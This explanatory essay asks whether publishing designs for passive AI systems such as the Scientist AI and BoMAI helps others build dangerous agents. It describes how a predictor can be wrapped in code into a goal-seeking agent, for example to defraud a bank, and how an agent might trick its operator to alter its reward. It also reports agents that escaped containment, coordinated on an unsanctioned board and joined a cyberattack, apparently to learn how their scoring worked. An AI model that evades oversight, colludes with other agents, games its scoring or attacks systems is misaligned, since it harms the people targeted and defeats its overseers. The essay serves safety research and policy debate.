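# Does publishing a design for a passive AI help others build a dangerous agent?

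## What a passive AI is and what a published design discloses

A passive AI is a system built only to make predictions or answer questions, with no goals or actions of its own. Researchers also call it non-agentic AI. An agent, by contrast, chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal, such as booking a trip or finding and repairing a fault in a large program. The leading AI companies are competing to build agents. A smaller group of researchers worries that people could lose control of very capable agents. They propose passive systems as a safer way to get many of the same benefits, and some of them have published detailed designs.

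A powerful predictor contains much of what a powerful agent needs, so a published design for a safe predictor might also help somebody who leaves out the safety parts build a dangerous agent. The risk depends on what a passive AI consists of and how much of that a publication reveals. The most fully described passive AI is the Scientist AI, a design that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 and that LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, is now developing.

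### Three parts of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) splits agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions a system can take to change things outside itself. Goal-directedness means that the system prefers some outcomes to others, all else being equal, and that this preference guides what it does.

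The parts do not always occur together. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent and still have no affordances. A chess program has a goal, because its search favours wins over losses. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal, though it acquires a rudimentary one if its developers artificially give one class twice the weight of another. Language models fall in between. A model that has only learned the statistics of human text is not goal-directed on this definition, but developers usually add goal-directedness afterwards by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Even without that step, code that puts a goal into the model's input at every turn can produce goal-directed behaviour.

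Bengio's September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* illustrates what the parts can do together. It describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

The 2025 paper's central claim about agency is that an AI needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose dangers of this kind on a catastrophic scale, so removing any one of the three would deal with most of the risk of losing control. Bengio and colleagues chose to work on two of them because agency comes in degrees and a safety measure may fail. They want to eliminate goal-directedness and limit affordances to outputting a probability, while making the AI as intelligent as possible. Publishing such a design is a worry because anyone who learns to build a very good passive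 AI has learned to build one of the three parts of a dangerous agent, and arguably the hardest one.

The description "no actions of its own" is also somewhat idealised. People act on a system's answers, so even a system on an isolated computer has some influence through its operators. For example, a widely trusted forecast that a bank will fail could cause it to fail. Much of the work on passive AI, old and new, concerns this influence.

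### From oracles to the Scientist AI

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control what they called an oracle, a powerful AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle is probably safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle with goals of its own can pursue them through its choice of answers, and a very intelligent one might do so without its questioners noticing.

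In a related exchange the same year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research organisation, for overlooking "tool AI", meaning systems that work like Google Maps. The program calculates a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. In Karnofsky's scheme, an agent and a tool both calculate which action would score best on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool reports it to a person along with the reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute that a system able to search a vast space of plans may return one whose dangers the human reader misses, and that making such a tool safe would take much the same research as making a safe agent. Neither of them was discussing publication, but if Karnofsky's scheme is roughly right, a design for the calculation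 is as useful for building an agent as for building a tool.

The 2025 paper describes the Scientist AI as similar to an oracle. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that had already formed. It instead proposes training the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences. It calls such a system "disinterested", meaning that the system has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about.

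### One question, from web page to answer

The pipeline in the 2026 paper runs from raw text to a released answer. A question adapted from one of the paper's examples illustrates how it works: is the Earth constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared? The Flat Earth Society states on its website that it is, to explain why things fall.

An ordinary language model would train on the text of that web page and learn to continue similar text. In the Scientist AI pipeline, the page enters the data as a record that the Society's list of frequently asked questions made this statement in 2025. The record is true even if the claim about the Earth is false. Bengio and colleagues call this conversion contextualization. By default, it treats a sentence as something that somebody claimed, with the source, venue and date attached, unless the sentence reports a direct measurement, the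 output of a program that ran, or a proven statement. Even "Hello!" becomes a report that a certain person said hello. The claim about the Earth becomes a latent variable, a statement whose truth nobody has observed and whose probability the system has to estimate. Whenever a record reports a claim, the candidate explanations for the record must include the truth of that claim.

The Predictor is the neural network that assigns the probabilities. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from starting with some initial weighting of hypotheses (the prior) and reweighting them by how well they account for the data. In symbols,

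P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where y is the statement in question, x is the context that the question supplies, D_n is the dataset of n records and P_0 is the prior, which favours hypotheses with short descriptions. For the Flat Earth question, one hypothesis is that the Society wrote its page because the Earth really does accelerate upward. Another is that some people hold or enjoy defending an unusual belief. Both account for the page. But gravity is about half a percent weaker at the equator than at the poles, and a rigid disc accelerating upward would produce the same pull everywhere, so the measurements in the dataset count heavily against the Society. A Predictor close to the posterior would therefore put the probability that the Society made the claim near one, and the probability that the claim is true near zero.

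On harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might bear on the answer, such as "gravity is weaker at the equator". The Predictor assigns probabilities to those statements, and the system averages over several sets of them. People can also inspect the resulting chain of reasoning. The authors call the Predictor's answers honest, meaning that the prior, the data and the type of model determine the answer it is meant to compute, and that no wish to affect the reader plays any part. Such an answer can still be wrong if the data are limited or the computation is inadequate.

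The developers minimise an objective, J, that equals zero only when every answer matches the posterior. Suppose that readers sympathetic to the Society dislike the answer and say so. In a commercial chatbot, such ratings can feed back into training and teach the model to please. Here, the objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice among its saved versions must not depend on what follows from releasing its answers. If people later observe a consequence, they may add it as an ordinary record to a larger dataset for a new training run. The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but training never favours one version because its answers had welcome effects.

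Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence-invariance. They illustrate it with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, where the Predictor's released forecast changes the odds of each step. Left and right are mirror images in this example, so a Predictor that treats them alike cannot steer the marker towards +5 without steering it equally towards −5. They acknowledge that it could still steer the marker towards zero, which stays in place when left and right are swapped. They add that the strength of the protection depends on how many usable symmetries of this kind exist, which they do not analyse. Because a half-trained Predictor will break symmetries through ordinary error, they apply the formal requirement to the training process rather than to each Predictor it produces along the way.

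Ordinary code, called the scaffold, stands between the Predictor and the person who asked. It first checks whether the answer would remain correct once released. This check is trivial for the Earth's motion, but traders may react to a price forecast, so the scaffold has to look for one that will still be correct after release. The scaffold then applies a guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event, H, and the code queries the Predictor for the probability of H with and without the answer's release. It compares the two probabilities in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold, α. The check therefore responds to relative changes. An answer that raised the risk of a disaster from one in a million to three in a million would add about 1.1, the same as one that raised it from one in a thousand to three in a thousand. Releasing the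 answer about the flat Earth adds practically nothing, so the person receives it, while a question about cultivating a dangerous pathogen might get no prediction.

The guardrail combines the Predictor's answer to a question about harm with a rule in the surrounding code, or scaffold. In this design, the scaffold also provides whatever agency a user needs, such as the ability to search or operate tools.

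### The safety theorem and what it leaves out

Honest training targets do not guarantee an honest network, because training is partly random and stops before it is perfect. The trained network will therefore differ from the posterior somewhere. Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is that these differences add up to a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it raises the log-odds of the harmful event H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. They judge how much harm results using the posterior P_n, which stands in for the unknown truth about the world.

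Their main theorem states that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof sorts all possible Predictors into bands of similar loss, meaning similar overall disagreement with the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band among freshly initialised networks, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. The chance of a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the chance of landing in a band times the share of dangerous Predictors there after training. No share exceeds C_bad × R_shell, and the chances of landing in the bands add up to one, so the total cannot exceed C_bad × R_shell either. As an invented example, if at most one freshly initialised network in a trillion were dangerous within any band, and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand,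 the risk would be at most one in a billion.

Everything therefore depends on the sizes of two quantities that, according to the paper, nobody can directly compute in practice. The paper argues that R_shell is small because serious harm takes coordination. For example, the Predictor might be the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually damage 100 healthy users, over 100 critical turns of conversation with each. To allow this, the Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

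That figure depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. A Predictor with one systematic blind spot, such as a tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, might make most of the 10,000 errors together. Bengio and colleagues offer the number only as an illustration, do not assume independence in the theorem, and concede that the rarity could disappear if harmful errors happen to lie in directions where networks can vary freely with little increase in loss. For C_bad, they argue that training has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors and so no reason to concentrate on them. That is plausible, but the formal condition requires only that C_bad be finite, and a finite number can be large enough to make the bound worthless. They also propose tests, such as searching deliberately for dangerous Predictors within a narrow band of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that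 R_shell is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

A reader who doubts all this can rely instead on a simpler result in the paper's appendix. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the guarded system becomes as safe as the posterior behind the same guardrail. This result still assumes that the guarded posterior is safe over a whole run of answers, since many answers that each pass the check could be harmful in combination.

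For the question of publication, the theorem's scope matters more than its strength. The theorem covers only the danger that the prescribed training produces a Predictor with something like hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor, the safety of agents built on top of one, mistakes from lack of data or computation, adversarial questions, or the interaction of several Predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a plain-language summary, repeats the main exclusions and adds that the organisation is currently researching agentic extensions. The theorem gives no assurance about what someone would get by taking the design and removing the guardrail, or by training the network towards a goal, because its conditions would no longer hold. The 2025 paper does discuss deliberate conversion into an agent, as a risk that calls for security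 measures and law as well as technical safeguards.

### Five levels of disclosure

"Publishing a design" can mean anything from describing what a developer hopes to build to releasing a working system. A developer might make five different things public, and they differ a good deal in how much work they save someone else.

| Level | What a reader obtains | Public for the Scientist AI as of early October 2026 |
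|---|---|---|
| Idea | The proposal that such a system could work, and its main components | Yes, since February 2025 |
| Safety argument | The definitions, assumptions and proofs that link the design to safety | Yes, since mid-2026 |
| Training method | The objective, data preparation and procedure, in enough detail to repeat them | In part |
| Code and data | Software that runs, and the records to train on | None found |
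| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model, which their holder can run and alter | None found |

The order runs only roughly from least to most helpful. Many makers of open-weight language models release weights while keeping their training data private. A safety argument may also teach a would-be builder less about capability than a short note on training would.

The training method is the hardest part to classify. Bengio and colleagues (2026) specify contextualization purely as a list of requirements and say they provide no completed algorithm for it, although the whole scheme relies on someone turning an enormous body of human text into properly attributed records. They describe the objective J mainly by one required property, that the posterior is its only minimum. They also sketch a way to arrange the objective in which one part learns explanations from past data, another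 extends those explanations to the future, and a block stops errors about the future from altering the explanations. They have not yet worked out whether this arrangement satisfies their own formal requirement.

The 2025 paper is more concrete about technique. Bengio and colleagues point to generative flow networks, a published family of methods that train a network to sample explanations in proportion to their probability, and cite work that has already used them to infer causal models from data. They caution that researchers had tried these methods only in specialised domains, with theories short enough for a fairly small network to write out, and had not yet shown that they scale up. A skilled team reading both papers would learn what to aim for and which tools to try first, but it would still have to invent the data pipeline and find out whether the training works at the necessary scale.

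Some of that may change as LawZero's work proceeds. LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms, and the public record lacks algorithms more than anything else. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) reported a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA, which LawZero called essential to training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany and still described the system as under development.

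No public copy of the code or weights had turned up by early October 2026, though that doesn't prove LawZero has released none. The full system is still under construction, so there may be little of either to release yet. LawZero probably hasn't yet decided whether to publish them, at least for a large and capable Predictor.

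## The argument that a safe design guides builders of unsafe agents

The worry about publication concerns somebody who never has access to the original system. This person reads the design, builds a predictor from it, and leaves out whatever would have kept the predictor passive. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Most of the difficulty of building a powerful agent lies in giving it a good understanding of the world.
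2. A published design for a passive AI shows readers how to obtain that understanding.
3. Readers can leave out the safety parts and still have a system that works.
4. Somebody will want to leave them out.
5. The number of people able to build from the design grows with time.

Therefore, publishing the design raises the danger that somebody will build a dangerous agent.

Suppose, for example, that a criminal group has built a predictor like the Scientist AI's and wants to defraud a bank. The group writes ordinary code that lists several possible next steps, queries the predictor for the chance that the fraud succeeds after each one, carries out the most promising step, records what happened, and repeats. At step t, the code chooses the action a that maximises

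P(G | h_t, a),

where G is the group's goal and h_t is the record of events so far. If the predictor gives a 2% chance of success after a forged email and a 5% chance after a phone call to the help desk, the code places the call, adds the reply to the record and queries the predictor again. The predictor still has no goal of its own, but the combined system does, and it is an agent. The guardrail in the Scientist AI design uses a similar calculation for the opposite purpose, to block harmful answers.

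Most possible steps are useless, so finding good ones to put on the list may be hard. Premise 1 depends heavily on how hard this is.

### Two arguments that people confuse with it

A related argument is that a passive AI may become an agent without anybody intending it. The short forum post *Tools want to become agents* gives a simple version. Somebody asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal using only the resources its owner controls, such as money, energy and social influence. The AI is itself one of those resources, and may be the best of them. The best plan may therefore be to put the AI in charge of carrying it out.

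An AI could develop dangerous goals by accident even if every reader of the design means well, and better safety research would reduce this danger. The safety theorem for the Scientist AI concerns these accidental goals, so whether its proof is perfect or has a gap does not affect what someone could do by adding a goal on purpose.

The other related argument is that a user may ask a passive AI for harmful knowledge, such as how to cultivate a pathogen. Unlike someone who builds a new system from the published design, that user needs access to a running system, and its operator can refuse the question or close the account.

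However, the boundary between asking harmful questions and converting the system into an agent is blurry. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe conversion as asking the Scientist AI what one should do to achieve some goal, such as building a dangerous new weapon, and continuously feeding it the observations that follow from each action. One such question is misuse of an answer, but a long series of them, with a person or code carrying out each step, amounts to an agent. A guardrail could interrupt the series on the developer's own computers, but a group with its own copy of the system could switch the guardrail off.

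### What would refute each premise

All five premises are at least partly empirical. One could test premise 1, that understanding is most of the difficulty, by giving several teams the same excellent predictor and measuring how long each takes to build an agent that can finish a task lasting weeks. If they could do this in a few days with ordinary code, the premise would look right. If most teams needed years and new training methods, it would be false, and a design for a predictor would provide less of what is needed to build an agent. The result might also depend on the task. For example, a predictor may correctly predict that bank staff will reset a password by telephone and still be of little use in conducting the call.

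Whether premise 2 is true depends on the design. It is false if a skilled team follows the design but cannot build a good predictor, or builds one no better than the language models anyone can download. For the Scientist AI, it is at most partly true so far, because much of the training method has not yet been published or invented.

Scientists often cannot tell from observation alone whether A causes B or something else causes both, and they usually settle the matter by intervening. A passive AI that only reads reports of other people's experiments could learn a lot of established science and still fall behind on new questions.

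Premise 3 is partly a matter of logic, because people who write their own code can omit any part of a design. Whether the remaining parts will work is an empirical question. The guardrail sits outside the Predictor, so removing it doesn't affect the Predictor's accuracy. But the rule that training must ignore the consequences of answers shapes how the Predictor learns, so dropping it might produce a system that flatters its users and predicts badly. If the Predictor's accuracy turned out to depend on the safety parts, omitting them would be self-defeating. That would be only a partial refutation, though, because the criminal group in the example could train the Predictor exactly as prescribed and put the goal in the surrounding code.

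Premise 4 is almost impossible to refute because one willing person or group anywhere would make it true. A more useful version concerns the share of capable groups that would be willing. That share would be small if passive systems did the same jobs equally well, or if governments could reliably detect and punish conversion. Premise 5 depends on the cost of computation and on algorithmic efficiency, and would be false if the cost of building from the design stopped falling.

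Even if all five are true, the conclusion needs a further assumption, which is that the builders would not have succeeded just as easily without the publication. A rough formula for the expected number of additional dangerous agents is

N × w × (s₁ − s₀),

where N is the number of groups able to try, w is the share of them willing to, s₁ is a willing group's chance of success with the published design, and s₀ is its chance without it. As an invented example, suppose that 200 groups could try over some period, 5% of them are willing, and the design raises their chance of success from 2% to 3%. That gives 200 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.1 additional dangerous agents.

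Suppose that N later grows to 2,000, but by then everybody has learned the same lessons from other publications. The difference between s₁ and s₀ is zero, and so is the publication's contribution, however many groups can try. A growing number of builders therefore makes publication more dangerous only while they can learn something from the design that they couldn't learn elsewhere. The formula also leaves out any agents that publication might help prevent, so a positive result doesn't by itself justify keeping a design secret.

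### Who has made the argument

The five-premise version is a reconstruction. The writers below make one or two of its steps, usually in passing and while discussing something else.

Bengio and colleagues, who designed the Scientist AI, come fairly close to making this argument. They warn that bad actors could turn a non-agentic AI into an unguarded agent for military or economic purposes. They say people might need to build a safe superintelligent agent as a defence against a rogue one, which an enemy could create by converting a passive AI. They add that regulations and treaties can reduce the risk but cannot remove it.

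That is a considerable concession in a paper written to steer developers away from superintelligent agents. Bengio and colleagues would first use the Scientist AI to help human researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible. But they clearly think the Scientist AI could be converted into an agent. They even suggest that "a Scientist AI turned into an agent", with its guardrails still in place, would be a good starting point for designing safer agents.

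These passages support premises 3 and 4, that people can remove the safety parts and that some will want to, but they concern an AI that already exists. The security measures that Bengio and colleagues recommend can keep a hostile actor away from a working system, but they can't stop anyone from downloading a published paper. The passages don't include the step from the system to its description (premise 2) or the growing number of builders (premise 5).

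*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related argument that some safety research could make matters worse by improving passive systems that future agents can use. Suppose a technique for understanding language models also makes their plans more reliable, taking them from slightly worse than a person's to slightly better. People gain little, because they could already plan at a human level. A future agent that plans poorly by itself but can query the model gains much more. The post therefore considers speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planners, so that agents arrive while the available planners are still weak.

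The post supports the idea that understanding is a large part of what an agent needs. But in the mechanism it describes, an agent queries a finished passive system, and nobody has to copy a design. The mechanism would apply just as much if LawZero published nothing and only sold access to the Scientist AI.

The older literature on oracles mostly concerns a different problem, which is how to control them. Armstrong and colleagues (2012) set out to analyse methods for doing this, which are useful only to an owner who wants to control the oracle.

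### An unambitious agent as a test case

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a restricted design, and it is fairly clear what a builder would get by leaving out the restrictions. The design is for a reinforcement learning agent, which chooses actions to earn a numerical reward, and not for a passive AI. "Unambitious" means that the agent doesn't seek power in the outside world, and "asymptotically" means that this is guaranteed only after enough learning.

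BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends and every remaining step earns nothing. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode is over, so taking over the world would come too late to increase that reward.

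Cohen and colleagues point out a loophole. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, and BoMAI might hypothesize that the stored number determines its reward and that an operator it had tricked could leave the room and get somebody to alter that number. To discourage such hypotheses, they give each one an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory it needs during an episode. If β is one half, for example, a hypothesis that needs ten more cells of memory than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight, other things being equal. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take more memory, so the penalty favours hypotheses on which the outside world doesn't matter until the episode is over.

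Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless hypotheses approaches one. The proof assumes that sufficiently accurate harmful hypotheses always need more memory than the true hypothesis. They support this assumption with an intuitive argument and some suggestive evidence from existing game-playing agents, but they do not prove it.

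The main text of the paper does not discuss a builder who omits the restrictions. Without the sealed room, the episodes and the memory penalty, the builder would have something close to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter described in a 2005 book. Cohen and colleagues expect that AIXI would eventually seek power to control its own reward. The builder would therefore have learned little that was not already public.

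The builder also could not run the result. BoMAI has to simulate the whole world under a vast number of hypotheses, and its designers call it "wildly intractable". They hope others will add its restrictions to a practical general intelligence once one exists. Their paper therefore contributes safety restrictions and leaves the capability to others, so premise 2 is false of it. LawZero hopes to offer a practical new way to get a very good predictor. If it succeeds, the argument about publication will apply much more strongly to the Scientist AI than to BoMAI.

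### Why somebody would leave the safety parts out

Premise 4 doesn't require anyone to be malicious. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents will outcompete passive systems because agents are worth more money and learn better.

An AI's owner has an economic reason to remove the person who must approve each step, and that reason gets stronger as the AI improves. Suppose a trading decision takes ten seconds, five for the AI and five for the human supervisor. Making the AI ten times as fast cuts the total only to 5.5 seconds, about 91% of which is the supervisor's time. While the supervisor still takes five seconds, no improvement in the AI can make the process more than twice as fast as it was originally.

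People can also make the results worse. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, players increasingly lost through mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, such as clicking on the wrong square. Branwen argues more broadly that customers want results. A driver using Google Maps wants to be at the destination, and good directions are a substitute for that.

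Branwen argues that agents also learn better because they can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. A clinical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need, and a learning system that picks its own data has a similar advantage. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best passive system, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. As Branwen acknowledges, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless. It also compares the best possible systems of each kind, which may be very different from what a particular group can build on its budget.

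The economic reason for building agents has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for a recent book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Bengio and colleagues add military advantage, the desire for power, and the wish of a few people to see AI replace humanity. They also cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about ten quadrillion US dollars today.

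These motives lead people to leave out different parts of the design. A company that sells agents would drop the ban on goals but keep enough safeguards to satisfy its customers and regulators. Somebody who wanted to see humanity replaced might drop all the safeguards too. The companies have the most money and skill, and they already have their own methods for building agents, so a passive design may help them only a little. The argument about publication is strongest for groups that want an agent, could afford to build one, and don't yet know how. Branwen's essay gives little reason to think there are many of them.

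The claim that agents learn better raises another difficulty, because it supports premise 4 but weakens premise 2. If acting is a much better way to learn about the world than watching, then the best way to build a system that understands the world is already to build an agent, and someone who wants an agent has little reason to start from a passive design.

The two premises can be reconciled. Branwen concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, though the least bad way to learn to control something complex. A builder who agreed would have the system learn mostly by prediction, then train it to act. A published passive design would help with the first stage, and the advantages of agency would give the builder a reason to continue to the second. This seems to be the most defensible version of the argument, but it assumes that prediction supplies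 most of the system's understanding, which is an empirical question.

### Whether oracles make coordination easier

If agents have such large advantages, a world that permits only passive AI looks unstable, because everybody would have to resist building something better. Steven Byrnes (2019) replied in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* that this reasoning is backwards. He marked the post as low confidence, and in 2022 he added a note that it contains errors and does not reflect his current thinking. One of its points is still worth considering because it applies to any safe design.

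Byrnes starts from the premise that every safe AI will have a more powerful and less safe alternative. For example, an agent that limits its own impact will achieve less than one that doesn't. Societies will therefore eventually have to agree not to build the more dangerous system, and he argues that agreeing would be easier while the AI in use only answers questions.

Byrnes gives two main reasons. The first is a technological barrier. A rogue employee at a company with a safe agent might need only to delete the code that makes it ask for permission. Turning an oracle into an agent would take more work, although he concedes that the barrier is "probably not that high". The second is that the rule for oracles is simple enough that an outside auditor has at least some chance of checking it, since the system may do nothing except put pixels on a screen. A rule about how much impact an agent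 may have would be much harder to write or enforce. Byrnes also suggests that people could ask the oracle how to design a safe agent. All of this assumes that somebody has already worked out how to build an oracle that gives honest and non-manipulative answers.

One reader of the post pointed out that keeping a person technically in charge may make little difference in practice. The same reader expected a company upgrading its system step by step to insist at every stage that the system was not yet an agent. Another asked about a voice assistant that can report the weather and also call an ambulance. Byrnes answered that it would count as an agent, so his definition covers an ordinary and popular phone feature. He also granted that if neither kind of agreement is achievable, it doesn't matter which would have been easier.

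Byrnes's case only partly answers the argument about publication, because his technological barrier stops staff from converting a finished oracle into an agent. Somebody who builds from a published design can include the goals and tools from the beginning, so there is nothing to convert. Their obstacle is building the predictor, which the design makes easier. The simple rule has a similar limitation. It could reduce the number of agents built openly by companies that submit to auditors, but a group working in secret would ignore it.

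His comparison between designs is more useful. Publishing a design for a safe agent probably gives away more than publishing one for an oracle, since the agent's design also covers planning and acting. In a reply headed *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued more broadly that anyone who knows how to build an aligned general AI could probably build a misaligned one by the same methods, whether or not passive systems were among its components. The commenter concluded that such a general danger is hardly an argument against any particular line of safety research.

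That conclusion is right about the choice between research programmes, since anyone who accepts the five premises should worry at least as much about publishing a detailed design for a safe agent as about publishing a passive one. But on those premises, publishing the passive design is still dangerous, even if many other publications share the danger. A developer who has finished such a design can publish all of it, part of it or none, and knowing that other designs would be worse to publish isn't enough to decide between these options.

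## The case for publishing passive designs

Few people have argued specifically for publishing a passive design. The arguments for it come mostly from LawZero's plans for the Scientist AI and from older disputes about releasing language models and reporting software flaws. Supporters of publication can argue that companies already build dangerous agents without such a design, that a safe design protects people only if others check and adopt it, and that defenders may gain more from it than attackers.

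### Companies already build dangerous agents

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

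METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked. Bengio cites the report in the September post on why agents misbehave and treats such incidents as misalignment, meaning AI behavior that nobody intended.

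A passive design almost certainly didn't help anyone build these agents. LawZero released its formal paper on the Scientist AI on 2 July, nine days before the attack began. In an April interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Bengio had said that the leading companies didn't really understand the approach, partly because the mathematics was still unpublished. The companies already have their own method for building agents like these, so publishing the design can't make them much more likely to succeed.

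Researchers made a similar argument in 2019, after OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe several groups that disagreed. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. A team at the University of Washington released Grover, a model designed to write fake news, partly because they thought bad actors could build one anyway.

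However, the students' success also supports the argument against publishing designs. OpenAI had withheld the weights but had already described how the model worked, and the students showed that two capable people could rebuild a model from its description. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about research in general: many groups may be able to recreate a model from a research paper, but very few outside the AI research community could have had the paper's original insights.

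They also object to a common version of the argument, in which a researcher publishes because somebody else soon will, or because the paper adds little to what is already public. They think researchers should ignore both considerations and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten papers each supply a tenth of what somebody needs to build a weapon, every author can truthfully call their own contribution small, even though the papers together supply everything needed. This rule makes good sense for work that others have yet to publish, because a shared policy could still change what they do, but less sense for methods that are already public, which no policy can take back.

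The best reply to the Hugging Face example is that a company with a working agent could still use a better predictor. Bengio told Wiblin that a Scientist AI should be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same data and computation. One reason is that it would have to reason in explicit steps and could check their probabilities against each other. Another is that a model that has learned what causes what should stay more accurate when circumstances change. A Scientist AI would use the same kinds of network and the same raw text as today's models, with a different training objective and differently prepared data, so a company could adopt it without discarding most of what it has built.

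Nobody has yet tested this on a large scale. Wiblin was sceptical, saying that companies would presumably be investing in the approach if it were more capable. Bengio answered that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current recipe. If Bengio is right, publication could show them a way to improve their agents. An agent attacking a company's computers, for example, would benefit from more accurate estimates of which steps the staff would notice. Publishing a passive design could therefore make later agents more capable, although keeping it secret won't prevent dangerous agents.

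### Checking and adopting the design

A safe design does little good unless the developers of the most powerful systems use it, and LawZero cannot afford to build at that scale by itself. When LawZero launched in June 2025, the Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported that Bengio planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training a Scientist AI at the same scale as the leading models. By April 2026, LawZero had raised about 35 million US dollars from philanthropists, but Bengio told Wiblin that a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions.

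LawZero plans two kinds of experiment for the demonstration. In one, it would train small models, with fewer than ten billion weights, from scratch by its own method and compare each with an ordinary open model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would continue training a larger existing model by its method. This is much cheaper than training from scratch but loses the mathematical guarantee. LawZero hopes deception will fall as this further training goes on, without a loss of capability.

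The team has already had difficulty measuring capability. Most open models score lower on standard tests after a little further training on anything, probably because their makers fitted them too closely to the tests. A lower score therefore doesn't show that LawZero's method has made the model worse.

These experiments depend on others releasing models whose weights LawZero can download and alter. The experiments also make LawZero's own publications more useful, because an outside laboratory that knew the training method could repeat the comparison. A company would have more reason to trust a result that a rival or a university had reproduced. Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero planned in the short term "to put out" its contextualization pipeline. If he meant publishing it, LawZero intends to release one of the main parts missing from the public record.

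The plan has partly worked. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the September 2026 funding will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. The C$300 million is still far short of the billions that a full-scale model would need. LawZero obtained it after publishing only its ideas and safety argument, with no known release of code or weights. This is some evidence that publishing helps win over governments, but it doesn't show that they need to see everything.

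Companies may not need to either. Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president of development and operations, told The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that LawZero might work with companies such as Cohere to build its core method into their systems. It could do so under a confidential contract. A more basic problem is that companies may ignore the work even if it succeeds. Wiblin worried that they are advancing too fast to consider good experimental results from outside, and Bengio agreed that they might not pay attention.

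In his written summary of the interview, Wiblin adds that critics say the approach might be less technically solid in practice and might arrive too late to matter. Both criticisms give LawZero some reason to publish early, because other researchers could look for the technical weaknesses and more people might finish the work sooner.

Outside checking is especially valuable for the Scientist AI because its safety theorem rests on assumptions that nobody has verified. Anyone with enough computing power can now attempt the tests that LawZero has proposed.

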